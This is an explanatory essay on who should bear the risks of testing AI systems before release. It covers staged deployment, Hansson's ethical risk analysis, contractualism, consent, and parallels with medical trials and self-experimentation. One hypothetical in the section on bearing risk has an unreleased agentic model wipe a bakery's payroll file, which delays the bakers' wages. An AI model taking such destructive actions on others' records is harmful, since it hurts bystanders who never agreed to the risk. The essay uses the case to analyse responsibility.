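# Who should bear the risk of testing a new AI system before public release

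## What testing risk is and who is exposed at each stage

Testing risk is the chance that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm while people are still finding out how it behaves. Today the question arises mostly with large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, operate a computer on their own. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each model before selling it. But a laboratory cannot reproduce everything the public will do with a product, and some faults appear only in use. Some people therefore have to be exposed to a system before anyone knows that it is safe. They could be the company's own staff, hired testers, a few chosen customers, the general public, or people who never use the system but are affected by what it does.

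A system can pass a laboratory test without a single failure and still fail many times after release. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, so the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the public then holds 100 million conversations with the system, up to 30,000 of them could go wrong without contradicting the test. To get the expected number of failures down to three, the developer would need 100 million clean test conversations, as many as the public would hold. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones, which is optimistic.

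The usual measures of risk don't help much with a new AI system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several senses of the word "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and its expected severity, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of the damage, such as the number of deaths. Professional analysts mostly use the second, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that they treat the probability as an objective frequency or propensity more than as someone's degree of belief. A new AI system has no track record from which to estimate a frequency. Testing is partly meant to provide one, so participants run a risk whose size nobody can yet tell them.

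### From the laboratory to the public

Developers usually widen access to a new AI system in steps and decide after each step whether to continue. This is called staged deployment. Companies vary the order and run some stages at the same time, but five stages are common.

The first stage is training and laboratory evaluation. The developer trains the model using data and its scores on practice tasks, then tests it. In principle, hardly anyone is at risk, because the model's output stays on the company's servers. But the people hired to label data and check outputs see some unpleasant material, and if the model can use tools and has internet access, a test can reach other people's computers.

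The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's staff use the unreleased model for real work. This work involves code and documents, some of which concern customers or business partners who do not know the model exists.

Unlike other early users, red-teamers deliberately try to make the system misbehave, so they see its worst output. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which companies, civil society groups and academics drew up together, calls these first three stages "closed development", in which only internal personnel and a limited number of outside testers have access.

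In a restricted release the developer lets in chosen outside organisations or people. If it does so to learn whether to release more widely, this is a beta test. (Partnership on AI uses "restricted" in another sense, for any model that people can reach only through an interface the developer controls, even if the whole public may use it.)

Testing continues after general release, when anyone can use the system, particularly at companies that practise iterative deployment, which means releasing early and gradually to learn from real use. If a company finds a fault at this stage, it can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), others can build on their own copies, and Partnership on AI warns that the developer will effectively be unable to shut those systems down. A large update restarts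 the process. Partnership on AI advises companies to renew their safety reviews when an update greatly expands what a model can do, but users who signed up for the old version may be testing the new one within a day.

The table shows who is usually exposed to testing risk at each stage. Exposure depends on who has access to the system and on what terms, and it varies between companies.

| Stage | Who is exposed | Do they know? | Did they agree? | Do they get paid? | Can they leave? |
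|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and laboratory evaluation | Researchers and data workers; bystanders if the system can reach outside networks | Workers yes, bystanders no | Workers by contract, bystanders no | Workers yes, bystanders no | Workers by refusing a task or quitting; bystanders no |
| Internal deployment | Staff; people whose data the staff handle | Staff yes, the others rarely | Staff as part of the job, the others no | Staff draw a salary, seldom anything for the risk itself | Staff only if refusal costs them nothing at work; the others no |
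| Red-teaming | Staff or hired testers | Yes, in general terms | Yes, by contract or as volunteers | Usually, though volunteers are not | Yes, often at the price of the fee |
| Restricted release | Chosen organisations, their employees and their customers | The organisation yes, the others perhaps | The organisation yes, the others often not | No; the organisation may pay for access | The organisation yes; the others depend on its choice |
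| General release | Users; anyone affected by what users do with the system | Users in part, bystanders no | Users accept terms of service, bystanders no | No; many users pay | Users yes, bystanders no |

Outsiders appear in every row except red-teaming, and their position barely improves from one stage to the next. The group with access to the system grows with each stage, and its members know less and are paid less.

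Expert opinion about AI risks in general supports the same conclusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered a survey in repeated rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. They rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. They judged users and "affected stakeholders", people affected by AI who don't necessarily use it, to be the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk. Firms that supply computing power and data got 2 on most. One expert wrote that "affected stakeholders bear the impact at population scale." The ratings are judgements rather than counts of injuries, and they cover AI after release as well as before.

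*Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* starts from the rule that one party may introduce a risk that another will bear if, and only if, the second has given informed consent. Scholars have studied that rule at length for doctors with patients and for researchers with research subjects, but much less for employers with employees and for producers with consumers. The table's column on agreement needs particular care because almost every "yes" in it belongs to one of those last two relationships.

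### Being harmed, paying and answering for it

When people say that a company should "bear the risk" of its own tests, they could mean that it should suffer the harm, pay for the harm, or answer for the decision to run the test. Each of these can fall to a different party.

In a hypothetical case, a developer lets an accounting firm try an unreleased model that can operate office software by itself. The model wipes the payroll file of one of the firm's clients, a bakery. Twelve bakers, none of whom had heard of the model, get their wages nine days late, and one misses his rent. The accounting firm's insurer covers the bakery's costs. The developer's head of release, who approved the firm's access, has to explain to a regulator why she thought the model was ready. So the bakers suffer the harm, the insurer pays, and the developer has to account for the decision.

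Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, divide the answering part further. Accountability, for them, is the duty to explain why something happened. Blame is a separate matter: a party deserves it only if it did wrong, acted freely, and knew or could reasonably have known what would follow. A moral duty to compensate depends in turn on blame. (They set aside legal liability, which can have other conditions.)

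This is a problem for testing, which is meant to find faults that nobody has foreseen. If the developer could not reasonably have known about the fault, on this account it owes the bakers an explanation but no compensation. That seems too lenient. The developer didn't know that the model would wipe a payroll file, but it knew that unreleased models have unknown faults and still gave this one access to other people's records. Whether that is enough to blame the developer probably depends on the precautions, especially whether anyone kept a backup.

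Payment is the easiest of the three to shift by contract. Douglas and colleagues cite Microsoft's promise to cover users' legal costs if work they make with its AI tools GitHub Copilot and the Azure OpenAI Service infringes copyright. The customer benefits, and the company makes the decisions and pays. A developer could make a similar promise to everyone in a beta test, but it would not prevent the payroll file from being lost.

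### Three roles and an ethical risk analysis

The philosophers Hermansson and Hansson proposed in 2007 that almost any decision about risk involves three roles: the risk-exposed, who may come to harm; the beneficiary, who gains; and the decision-maker, who chooses. One party can hold two of the roles or all three. As Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, set out the model, it comes with seven questions about how the roles relate:

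1. How far do the exposed people gain from their exposure?
2. Do risks and benefits fall fairly?
3. Could compensation, or a different distribution, make things less unfair?
4. How much of the decision lies with the people who run the risk?
5. Can they get all the relevant information?
6. Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include?
7. Does the decision-maker gain from the exposure of others?

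Some of these questions have awkward answers when the risk is a test. On the fifth, the developer itself lacks some of the relevant information, so it can disclose only what it has found so far and how much it has not yet checked. The sixth brings to mind future generations in the case of nuclear power, but with a general release it also covers living people whom the developer cannot identify beforehand. The answer to the seventh is nearly always yes, since a developer learns how to improve its product from what happens to the people who try it. On the third, Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand note that payment for accepting a risk can look like a bribe. They also stress that what counts as fair depends on one's moral theory. The model helps to lay out a case, but reaching a verdict requires other arguments.

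Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, built a three-step procedure around the roles. The analyst first lists everyone concerned and records which roles each holds, then examines the combinations of roles and picks out the ethically troubling ones. Finally, the analyst deliberates about those combinations, weighing risks against benefits for each individual, examining how these are distributed across groups, and asking whose rights are at stake and who has power over whom. Hansson meant the procedure to supplement the ordinary analysis of probabilities and severities, which leaves out matters such as justice and agency.

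People can decide on a risk, gain from it or be exposed to it, and these three roles allow seven combinations, not counting people who hold none. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) names the two that Hansson's method marks as most problematic. In the first, a party decides and gains without being exposed, which tempts it to take risks that fall on others. In the second, people are exposed but have no say and gain nothing. The two often occur in the same arrangement. The paper also calls for scrutiny when people are exposed and gain but have no say. They may benefit overall, but someone else made the choice for them, and if the gain is small and the possible loss large, they are hardly better off than people who gain nothing.

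Ishmaev and colleagues apply the method to a case far from AI: rollups, which are services that process cryptocurrency transactions in bundles, away from the main blockchain, to make them cheaper. Users are exposed to the risk and get lower fees, while operators collect fees and control the software. In 111 of the 129 projects examined, or 86%, operators could change the software instantly, leaving users who disliked the change no time to take their money out first. Few of the 32 incidents the researchers collected came from such upgrades, and most were outages. They still gave the problem a high priority because a bad upgrade could do great damage to people who had no chance to withdraw. An AI user faces something similar when a company replaces the model underneath a service overnight, since she can leave only after she has been exposed to the new model.

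In the bakery case, the developer decided and gained. The accounting firm had a say, expected to gain and ran some risk, so it held all three roles. The bakers were exposed to the risk without having a say or expecting to gain. Douglas and colleagues point out that self-driving taxis divide people in much the same way: a passenger chose the ride and benefits from it, while a pedestrian on the same street can do little to stop the company short of campaigning for a ban.

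One remedy is to have the party that decides and gains use the system first. This is less simple when that party is a company, because its employees do the testing. An engineer whose manager tells her to use the unreleased model is exposed to the risk and gains something through her salary, but she may have no more say than a customer would.

### What kind of harm

Douglas and colleagues borrow a list of AI harms that includes physical and mental harm, breaches of privacy, and damage to social cohesion. For deciding who should be exposed first, it is more useful to sort harms by whether money can repair them and whether a developer can confine them to people who agreed to the risk.

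Distress mainly affects people who read or view disturbing output, especially red-teamers and data workers. Developers can do a lot to reduce it. Partnership on AI asks companies to pay data workers above the local living wage, let them opt out of tasks and give them a way to report problems. It also recommends extending such policies to new kinds of labour, including red-teaming.

A financial loss can be repaid in full, given time and someone willing to pay. Data loss is harder to repair because, although a backup can restore a deleted file, nothing can make a leaked medical record private again.

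A system can cause physical injury once it controls a vehicle or another machine, or once people act on its medical advice. Compensation still matters to the injured person, but it doesn't undo the injury, so who was exposed and whether they had agreed are more important in these cases.

Some harms would be too widespread for anyone to compensate. A system that helped someone spread a dangerous pathogen, or that disabled a country's power supply, would hurt people at every stage in the table and people outside it. Testing internally first wouldn't protect the public, because an accident of this kind would reach them as surely during an internal test as after release. The developer couldn't afford to pay for the damage either. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, which makes the expected harm $10 million. A company worth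 $100 billion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is $100,000, or 1% of the total. The people harmed would bear the other 99%, even if the company had promised to pay for everything.

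## Principles for imposing risk on other people

Suppose a developer has built a model that tells people which medicines they can take together, and is considering two ways to test how often its advice injures someone. In Plan A, 500 paid and informed volunteers each ask the model about 1,000 questions over a year and follow its advice. In Plan B, the developer switches the model on inside a popular health app without telling anyone, and a million users ask one question each. One answer in a million leads to a serious injury, equally bad in both plans. Each volunteer runs a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and each user a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. The expected number of injuries is 0.5 under Plan A and 1 under Plan B, and the chance of at least one injury is 39% under A and 63% under B.

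This section assumes that the developer would learn about as much from 500 volunteers as from a million strangers, because it can follow the volunteers more closely. Philosophers have proposed several principles for deciding when one party may put another at risk, and the principles don't all favour the same plan.

### Adding up the expected harm

The simplest rule is to minimise total expected harm. If person i has a probability p_i of suffering a harm of size h_i, the total is the sum of p_i × h_i over everyone. This rule favours Plan A, which has 0.5 expected injuries compared with 1 for the alternative. The total is the same whether or not the volunteers consent.

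The usual argument for minimizing expected harm depends on large numbers. Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a region that expects 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance largely evens out, so compulsory seat belts save about 100 lives a year. In a single decision about a rare event, chance has no opportunity to even out. A 0.001 chance of killing 50 people has a lower expected toll than a 0.1 chance of killing one (0.05 deaths against 0.1), but nobody can know that choosing it will save anyone. A defender of the rule can reply that regulators apply it to thousands of decisions, over which luck evens out. Hansson accepts this reply, except for disasters such as nuclear war, which are too large for any number of other decisions to balance.

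Hansson also objects that the rule of minimizing expected deaths ignores who gets hurt. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and the only available repairman can stop it but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so the rule sends in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him. About nine more expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, and plenty of people would send him in. But they would owe him a justification that considers him as well as the total.

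Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, adds that averages hide how badly things can go for one person. In his example, a society of 50 people shares out 100 gold coins. It could give everyone two coins, or it could give half the people two coins each and the other half a lottery ticket with even odds of paying eight coins or costing four. Each ticket is worth two coins on average, so the two arrangements have the same expected value, though the second leaves about a dozen people in debt. Economists can give large losses extra weight, which Jonker finds inelegant. That would count against the lottery, but a gain to one person could still cancel a loss to another in the total.

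### A right not to be put at risk

Another principle starts from the individual and gives everyone a right not to be put at risk by others. It would allow Plan A, because the volunteers have waived the right, and forbid Plan B, but it would also forbid nearly everything else. Hansson points out that anyone could veto his driving through town, and that he could veto their heating with coal. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of making toast, which exposes another person to a risk of dying in a fire on the order of one in billions.

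An obvious fix is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that a theory of rights had no principled way to choose one. The tradition he was discussing sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, since stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, and a minimum probability looks just as arbitrary. Risk analysts choose thresholds anyway. According to Hansson, most proposals treat a risk of death as being of little concern below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Plan B's risk of injury is no higher than 1 in a million. But if a thousand companies each ran a Plan B on the same users, every user would face about the same 1 in 1,000 risk as a volunteer in Plan A, without payment or any say.

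Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, qualifies the right differently, by asking what a general rule would do to people. People may impose a risk, within limits, if a general ban on it would take away too much of everyone's freedom to act. They need a sufficient reason if a general permission would do too much damage to people's well-being. Driving seems to belong to the first category. An unannounced test on a million app users is harder to place in that category, since the developer could have announced the test and still run it. Both categories leave a lot to judgement about what counts as "too much".

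It is also unclear what the developer has done to the 999,999 or so users who come to no harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose essay "Imposing Risks" dates from the 1980s, called risks that never turn into harm "pure risks". Steigleder reports the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's argument that such risks are not harms. Suppose a quarter of the workers who breathe a certain toxin fall seriously ill, because only they have a bodily trait that lets it act. A worker without the trait was never going to fall ill from the toxin, and the 25% describes the group and our ignorance of who has the trait. Perry still thinks that imposing the risk can infringe rights, because people have an interest in the security of their health as well as in health itself.

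John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, argues that putting someone at risk wrongs her by reducing her autonomy. He compares it to laying traps where she might walk, which leaves her fewer safe options. A reviewer for Jotwell (2013), an online journal about legal scholarship, objected that if the victim never notices the risk and never comes to harm, her options are "limited" only in a metaphorical sense.

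*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) argues that imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if it doesn't reduce their options. The argument draws on republican political philosophy, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A person is dominated in the same way when someone else has unchecked power to decide how safe she will be. On this view, Plan B seems wrong even if nobody gets hurt, because the developer alone decided what a million people would be exposed to, and they could neither contest the decision nor avoid its effects. Drivers also have some power over pedestrians' safety, but Maheshwari and Nyholm object to unchecked power, and drivers need licences and answer to courts. If they are right, giving an outside body the power to stop the test would remove part of the wrong without changing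 the probability of harm.

### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

In his own answer, first published in 2003, Hansson keeps the right not to be exposed to risk but asks when something can override it. He reaches this answer in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* by rejecting a series of rules. If a benefit to anyone can justify a risk, people who live next to a polluting factory can be made to suffer for the profit of the whole country. If only a benefit to the exposed person counts, nobody may drive, because a stranger's driving doesn't benefit the people it endangers. But they do benefit from an arrangement in which everyone may drive, so the next rule allows people to exchange equal risks.

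That rule is still too narrow, because people also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, someone may live near factory A, whose product she never buys, and use a product from factory B, whose neighbours buy factory A's product. Hansson therefore widens the rule to any social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. But this would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final version also requires the system to be fair. Others may expose a person to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits her.

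Whether either plan meets the criterion depends on facts that the example leaves out. Plan B might pass if all app users took turns trying new models first and all got better advice in return. It would fail if subscribers to a premium version always waited until the free users had found the faults. Plan A could also fail if the volunteers needed the fee and would never be able to afford the finished product.

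Hansson's criterion depends mostly on what counts as "equitable", which he doesn't define. He calls the criterion preliminary and admits that it needs filling in. But it does require a developer defending a test to show that it is acceptable for each particular person to bear the risk, whereas the expected-harm rule requires the developer to show only that the risk itself is acceptable.

### Contractualism before and after the fact

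Contractualism judges an act only by whether it can be justified to each person. In the version developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that a person can object only to what a principle does to her and can't add other people's objections to her own. So a doctor who can either save Ann's life or cure any number of headaches should save Ann.

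When nobody knows who will get hurt, contractualists have to decide when to compare people's objections. In the ex ante form, they compare them beforehand, based on each person's prospects, so an objection to a 0.1% chance of death is a thousandth as strong as an objection to certain death. In the ex post form, they compare them based on how people end up, so whoever dies has the full objection. Scanlon began with the ex post form and later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's (2015) *Contractualism and social risk*.

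In Frick's main example, as Rüger recounts it, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of every child. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of no protection, so about 1,000 children will die. Judged by how the children end up (ex post), the first vaccine is better, because a dead child has a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg. Judged by each child's prospects beforehand (ex ante), the second is better. If full health is worth 10, life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine gives each child an expected 9.99, compared with 8 for the first. Someone who cared only about one child would therefore choose the second, and Frick argues that what is right for each child alone is right for all of them together. Afterwards, one could truthfully tell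 every family that the choice was the best one for their child when it was made.

Rüger rejects this argument, though he finds it seductive. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of strong glass and one of weak glass. Someone else must choose whether the villain shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the strong ones, whose splinters will disfigure 25 people and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If she can see who is in the weak box, both forms of contractualism require her to save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante form lets the person in the weak box die to spare the others a much smaller harm. Rüger objects that contractualism was supposed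 to prevent this kind of trade between one life and many small harms. A defender of the ex ante form can accept the result, since every hostage would choose that shot if asked beforehand.

The opaque boxes show a danger in testing any product: the less a developer finds out about its users, the weaker their objections look. Suppose that nearly all the risk in Plan B falls on 1,000 users with a rare kidney disease. Their real risk is about 1 in 1,000, as high as a volunteer's, though the average across all users is 1 in a million. Frick's view gives them some protection. He allows people to remain ignorant of who is in danger when finding out would be very expensive, which suggests that a developer can't plead ignorance if it could have identified these users with a single question at sign-up. Another response, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is to discount objections by the objective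 risk instead of by what the decision-maker knows.

The ex post form has trouble with small risks spread over so many people that they are almost certain to harm someone. Road building and air travel will kill somebody, and a death is worse than any traveller's inconvenience, so on a strict reading both have to stop. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. This avoids the strict reading but requires deciding how much weight to give each.

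Both forms have difficulty with the number of people affected. In another of Frick's examples, a mining company can rescue a trapped miner called Jones, or spend the money on safety and cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. The ex ante form clearly supports rescuing Jones, because his certain death outweighs a two-point reduction in anyone's risk. Frick says the ex post form implies leaving him to die, since two expected deaths outnumber one and Scanlon lets numbers break the tie when the gravest objections are equal. Rüger replies that two deaths are only an average. The chance of at least two is about 60%, and an ex post contractualist can take that into account. If there are 1,000 other miners, rescuing Jones means 20 more expected deaths. Frick concedes that his view goes too far once enough people are at risk, and he appeals to overall well-being to correct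 it. Rüger thinks a theory has little value if it borrows from its rival whenever it runs into trouble. But the ex post form also needs numbers to break ties, and it seems doubtful that anyone can do without them altogether.

If only the size of the risk counts, the ex ante form favours B, because a volunteer's objection is a thousand times stronger than a user's. But the ex ante form is meant to compare whole prospects, including the fee. If the fee is worth more to a volunteer than avoiding the risk, she expects to gain and has little to object to. Under the ex post form, the gravest objection to either plan is that of a seriously injured person, so the plans tie. Breaking the tie by the number of injuries favours A, which has half an expected injury against one for B. Rüger's use of likelihoods also favours A, because the chance that someone is injured is 39% under A and 63% under B.

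In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska argues that equal expected losses don't always deserve equal treatment. Contractualism is about justifying our actions to actual people, so it gives priority to standpoints that we know someone occupies. In both plans, it is uncertain whether anyone will be injured. With ten million users instead of one million, at least one injury would be almost certain (99.995%), and the developer would have to justify the test to a real person it couldn't identify.

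### Compensation and consent

A developer could also try to justify the test by compensating anyone it harms. Nozick considered allowing people to cross others' boundaries if they compensate the victims in full, but he objected that some acts frighten people even when they know they would be paid, and compensating only the victims does nothing for those who were afraid but weren't harmed. He also objected that if victims get just enough to be no worse off than before, the party who imposed the risk keeps all the gain. Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity can owe compensation too. For example, those who forbid someone with epilepsy to drive should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis.

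According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, compensation is harder to justify on the ex ante form of contractualism than one would expect. In the vaccine case, if the risk is justifiable because it was in each child's interest beforehand, the parents of a child who dies have already had their justification. The ex post form gives them an objection that remains after the death, and so a natural ground for compensation.

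The plans also differ in whether the developer could compensate the person who was injured. In Plan A the developer knows the volunteers and can examine each of them. In Plan B it may never find out that anyone was injured. Hansson's rule of thumb is that epidemiologists can reliably detect an added risk only if it raises the existing rate by at least about a tenth. If 200 of the million users would have suffered the same injury anyway, one more would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation from year to year. Even if the developer learned that there had been one extra injury, it couldn't tell which of the 201 injured people to compensate.

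Consent favours A as well. As a general requirement, it has the same problem as the unqualified right, because everyone could block everyone else. Hansson finds hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under suitable conditions, no easier, because reasonable people use different rules for deciding under risk. But neither problem prevents a developer from asking app users, who could accept or decline a new model with one tap. A developer can cite the stalemate as a reason for not asking people it can't identify, but not for failing to ask its own customers.

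Jonker's Participation Principle gives people whom a decision may harm a part in making it, beyond accepting or refusing it. His reason is that people differ in how much risk they find tolerable, and a decision-maker can't reliably work this out for them. Their choices can be interpreted in several ways, and someone who is bold with money may be timid about her health. A decision can also change the attitudes of the people it affects. The volunteers in Plan A agreed to a finished plan, so they had less say than Jonker asks for. He also warns that people who want a deal have reason to appear less worried about risk than they are, which must be true of some people who volunteer for a fee.

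### Who gains, and who can least afford to lose

Even with consent, it can seem wrong that one party takes the risk while another profits. Hansson observes that it matters morally whether someone who hopes to make a fortune risks his own life or another person's. The natural conclusion is that those who gain should carry the burden, and the argument that builders should try their own systems first applies this idea. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, develops a version that doesn't require those who gain to be harmed. On this version, safety standards should protect those who would otherwise lose, and can direct some of the activity's benefits to them.

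Neither plan puts the developer at physical risk, but A makes it pay the volunteers. Once the model works, it seems right for the public to share the burden, since it gains too if it gets better advice about medicines. But during the test, the developer is fairly sure to gain because it learns something whatever happens, while the users' gain depends on a product that may fail.

The people least able to absorb a loss may need protection even if they stand to gain. Jonker writes about poor countries, where one bad harvest or illness can trap a family in poverty permanently. His Vulnerability Veto requires the decision-maker to be risk-averse about losses to the most vulnerable when those affected can't properly take part in the decision. A million app users will include people with failing kidneys and people who can't afford to see a doctor if the advice makes them ill. The developer can protect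 such people during the test by keeping them out of Plan A, but the product they get at release will then be untested on people like them, unless the developer adds a later stage with closer medical supervision.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

So far we have assumed the developer knows that one answer in a million causes an injury, but developers run tests to learn things like this. Now suppose the developer doesn't know the rate, or whether the volunteers' questions are as dangerous as the users'. The table compares the verdicts.

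| Principle | Probabilities known | Probabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Least total expected harm | A | No answer without a guess |
| Unqualified right | A, because the volunteers waive it; B is forbidden | The same |
| Right above a threshold | A by waiver; B too, if the threshold is above 1 in a million | A by waiver; no answer on B |
| Hansson's fair system | Depends on who takes the risks and who benefits | Can still condemn an unfair system, but can't confirm that anyone gains |
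| Ex ante contractualism | B on the size of the risk; possibly either, once the fee counts | No answer without a guess |
| Ex post contractualism | A tie, or A if numbers or likelihoods count | A tie, with nothing to break it |
| Compensation | A | A, if the developer could pay for many injuries |
| Consent | A | A, if the volunteers know that the risk is unknown |
| Those who gain carry the burden | A comes closer | The same |
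| Protection of the vulnerable | A, with screening | A, more firmly |

When the probabilities are unknown, most principles that depend on how people treat each other still give an answer, unlike most that compare sizes of risk. Someone who judges risks by expected harm could object that one can always calculate with a best guess. Hansson describes this Bayesian approach, which assigns a probability to every uncertain claim, and thinks it asks more than people can manage. It is also unclear whose guess should count. The developer wants to release its product and will probably guess low, and Hansson notes that for a layperson the chance that the experts are wrong can be a large part of the risk.

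Thomson thought that what a person ought to do depends on the facts, including facts she doesn't know. On that view, the developer may learn only after the test whether it should have run it. Hansson considers a related view, on which an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse acted rightly if the bridge holds. He rejects it because it gives no guidance when the engineer has to decide. According to a Jotwell review of his book, Oberdiek judges an act by the evidence and adds a duty to take reasonable care in looking for more. On his view, a developer would have to carry out inexpensive, safe checks before deciding whether to run the test.

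Even a little knowledge about the risks can be enough to choose between the plans. If the volunteers' questions are on average less than twice as dangerous as the users', Plan A has the lower expected harm whatever the injury rate is, because the volunteers ask half as many questions. Plan A is also easier to stop. Suppose the true rate is one injury per 1,000 answers. The 500 volunteers ask about 1,400 questions a day in total, so the first injury would probably happen on the first day, and the developer could end the test if the injury was noticed quickly. Under Plan B, a million people could have their answers before anyone noticed, and about 1,000 of them would be injured.

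The developer could also run the plans one after the other. If Plan A ended without an injury, the developer could be about 95% confident that the injury rate was below 6 per million answers, assuming that the volunteers' questions resembled everyone else's. A release to a million users would then be expected to cause at most about six injuries. This is the reasoning behind scaling up gradually, one of the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's conditions for responsible experiments with new technology. The volunteers take on the least understood part of the risk, and if the developer tells users the resulting figure, they can base their consent on it.

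## Medical trials: volunteers, and researchers who tested on themselves

Medical researchers have long had to expose people to products whose dangers nobody fully knows, so they test them in a fixed order. Laboratory and animal tests come first. Next, a small group of people, usually healthy volunteers, takes low doses, and trials in larger groups of patients follow. The company developing the drug must present evidence from each stage before it may begin the next.

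### What each step has to show

Animal studies must show which organs a drug damages and at what dose. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), scientists examine organs and tissues from at least two species over a range of doses. They look for the highest dose that causes the animals no observable harm, and the company usually sets the first human dose at a fraction of it. The company can instead start below the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people.

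Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 100 people and have to show which doses people can tolerate. Investigators raise the dose in steps until they reach a preset limit or too many volunteers have bad symptoms. Phase 2 trials enroll patients who have the disease, often a few hundred, and have to produce some evidence that the drug works at a tolerable dose. In phase 3, investigators typically assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the new drug, an existing treatment or a placebo. The results have to persuade a regulator that the benefits outweigh the harms. Monitoring continues after approval, because a side effect that occurs in about 1 in 1,000 patients can be absent from a trial of 3,000.

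The people who face the most unknown risk therefore have the least to gain medically. A phase 3 patient might get better because of the drug, but a healthy phase 1 volunteer can't, and the Royal Statistical Society lists only payment, learning about research and altruism as possible returns. (Cell-killing cancer drugs are an exception, since they are tested on patients from the start.) In terms of Hansson's three roles, the volunteers are exposed to the risk, while the company and future patients are the main beneficiaries. The volunteers decide whether to take part, but the company designs the trial, and a regulator and an ethics committee decide whether it may go ahead. Companies now normally test a new drug first on paid strangers, under formal rules, rather than on the people who made it.

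### Researchers who went first

Some researchers have tested on themselves. In 1984 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall, an Australian physician, and the pathologist Robin Warren suspected the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Marshall had failed to infect piglets with it, so he had his own stomach examined, found it normal and drank a culture of the bacteria. He soon became nauseous and started vomiting. A tissue sample on the tenth day showed that his stomach was inflamed, though the inflammation had largely gone by the fourteenth. He never developed an ulcer, so the experiment showed only that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach. It took trials of antibiotics in ulcer patients to establish that it caused ulcers. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

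A researcher died during the yellow fever experiments. In 1900 the US Army sent a commission of four doctors under Walter Reed to Cuba, where Carlos Finlay had long argued that mosquitoes carried the disease. Scientists knew of no animal they could infect, so members of the commission agreed to experiment on themselves. James Carroll let a mosquito feed on him and nearly died. Jesse Lazear fell ill a few weeks later and died at 34. The commission reported that a stray mosquito had bitten him in a hospital ward, but many historians believe he infected himself on purpose. The other two members did not run the same risk, because Reed was in Washington at the time and Aristides Agramonte's colleagues thought he was immune.

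The two infections were only weak evidence that mosquitoes spread yellow fever, because Carroll and Lazear had both worked around patients. Reed then set up an isolated camp, named it after Lazear and recruited soldiers and Spanish immigrants. The immigrants signed contracts that described the danger and promised them $100 in gold, with another $100 if they caught the disease. Several did, and all recovered. These controlled experiments, in which volunteers took most of the risk, convinced other scientists that mosquitoes spread the disease.

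The yellow fever work came up again when the Nuremberg Code was drafted. American judges issued the Code in 1947 at the end of the trial of Nazi doctors who had tortured and killed prisoners in experiments. Article 5 forbids any experiment if there is prior reason to believe it will cause death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects."

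The exception is hard to defend if the experiment has other subjects. Suppose an experiment will probably kill two of its ten subjects. If one of the ten is the physician in charge, the other nine still each face a one in five chance of death. Her consent covers only her own life. She might also win a Nobel Prize if the experiment works, while the others get a fee. Her willingness to take part shows that she believes in the experiment, but the researchers who believe most strongly in their ideas aren't necessarily the best judges of the danger.

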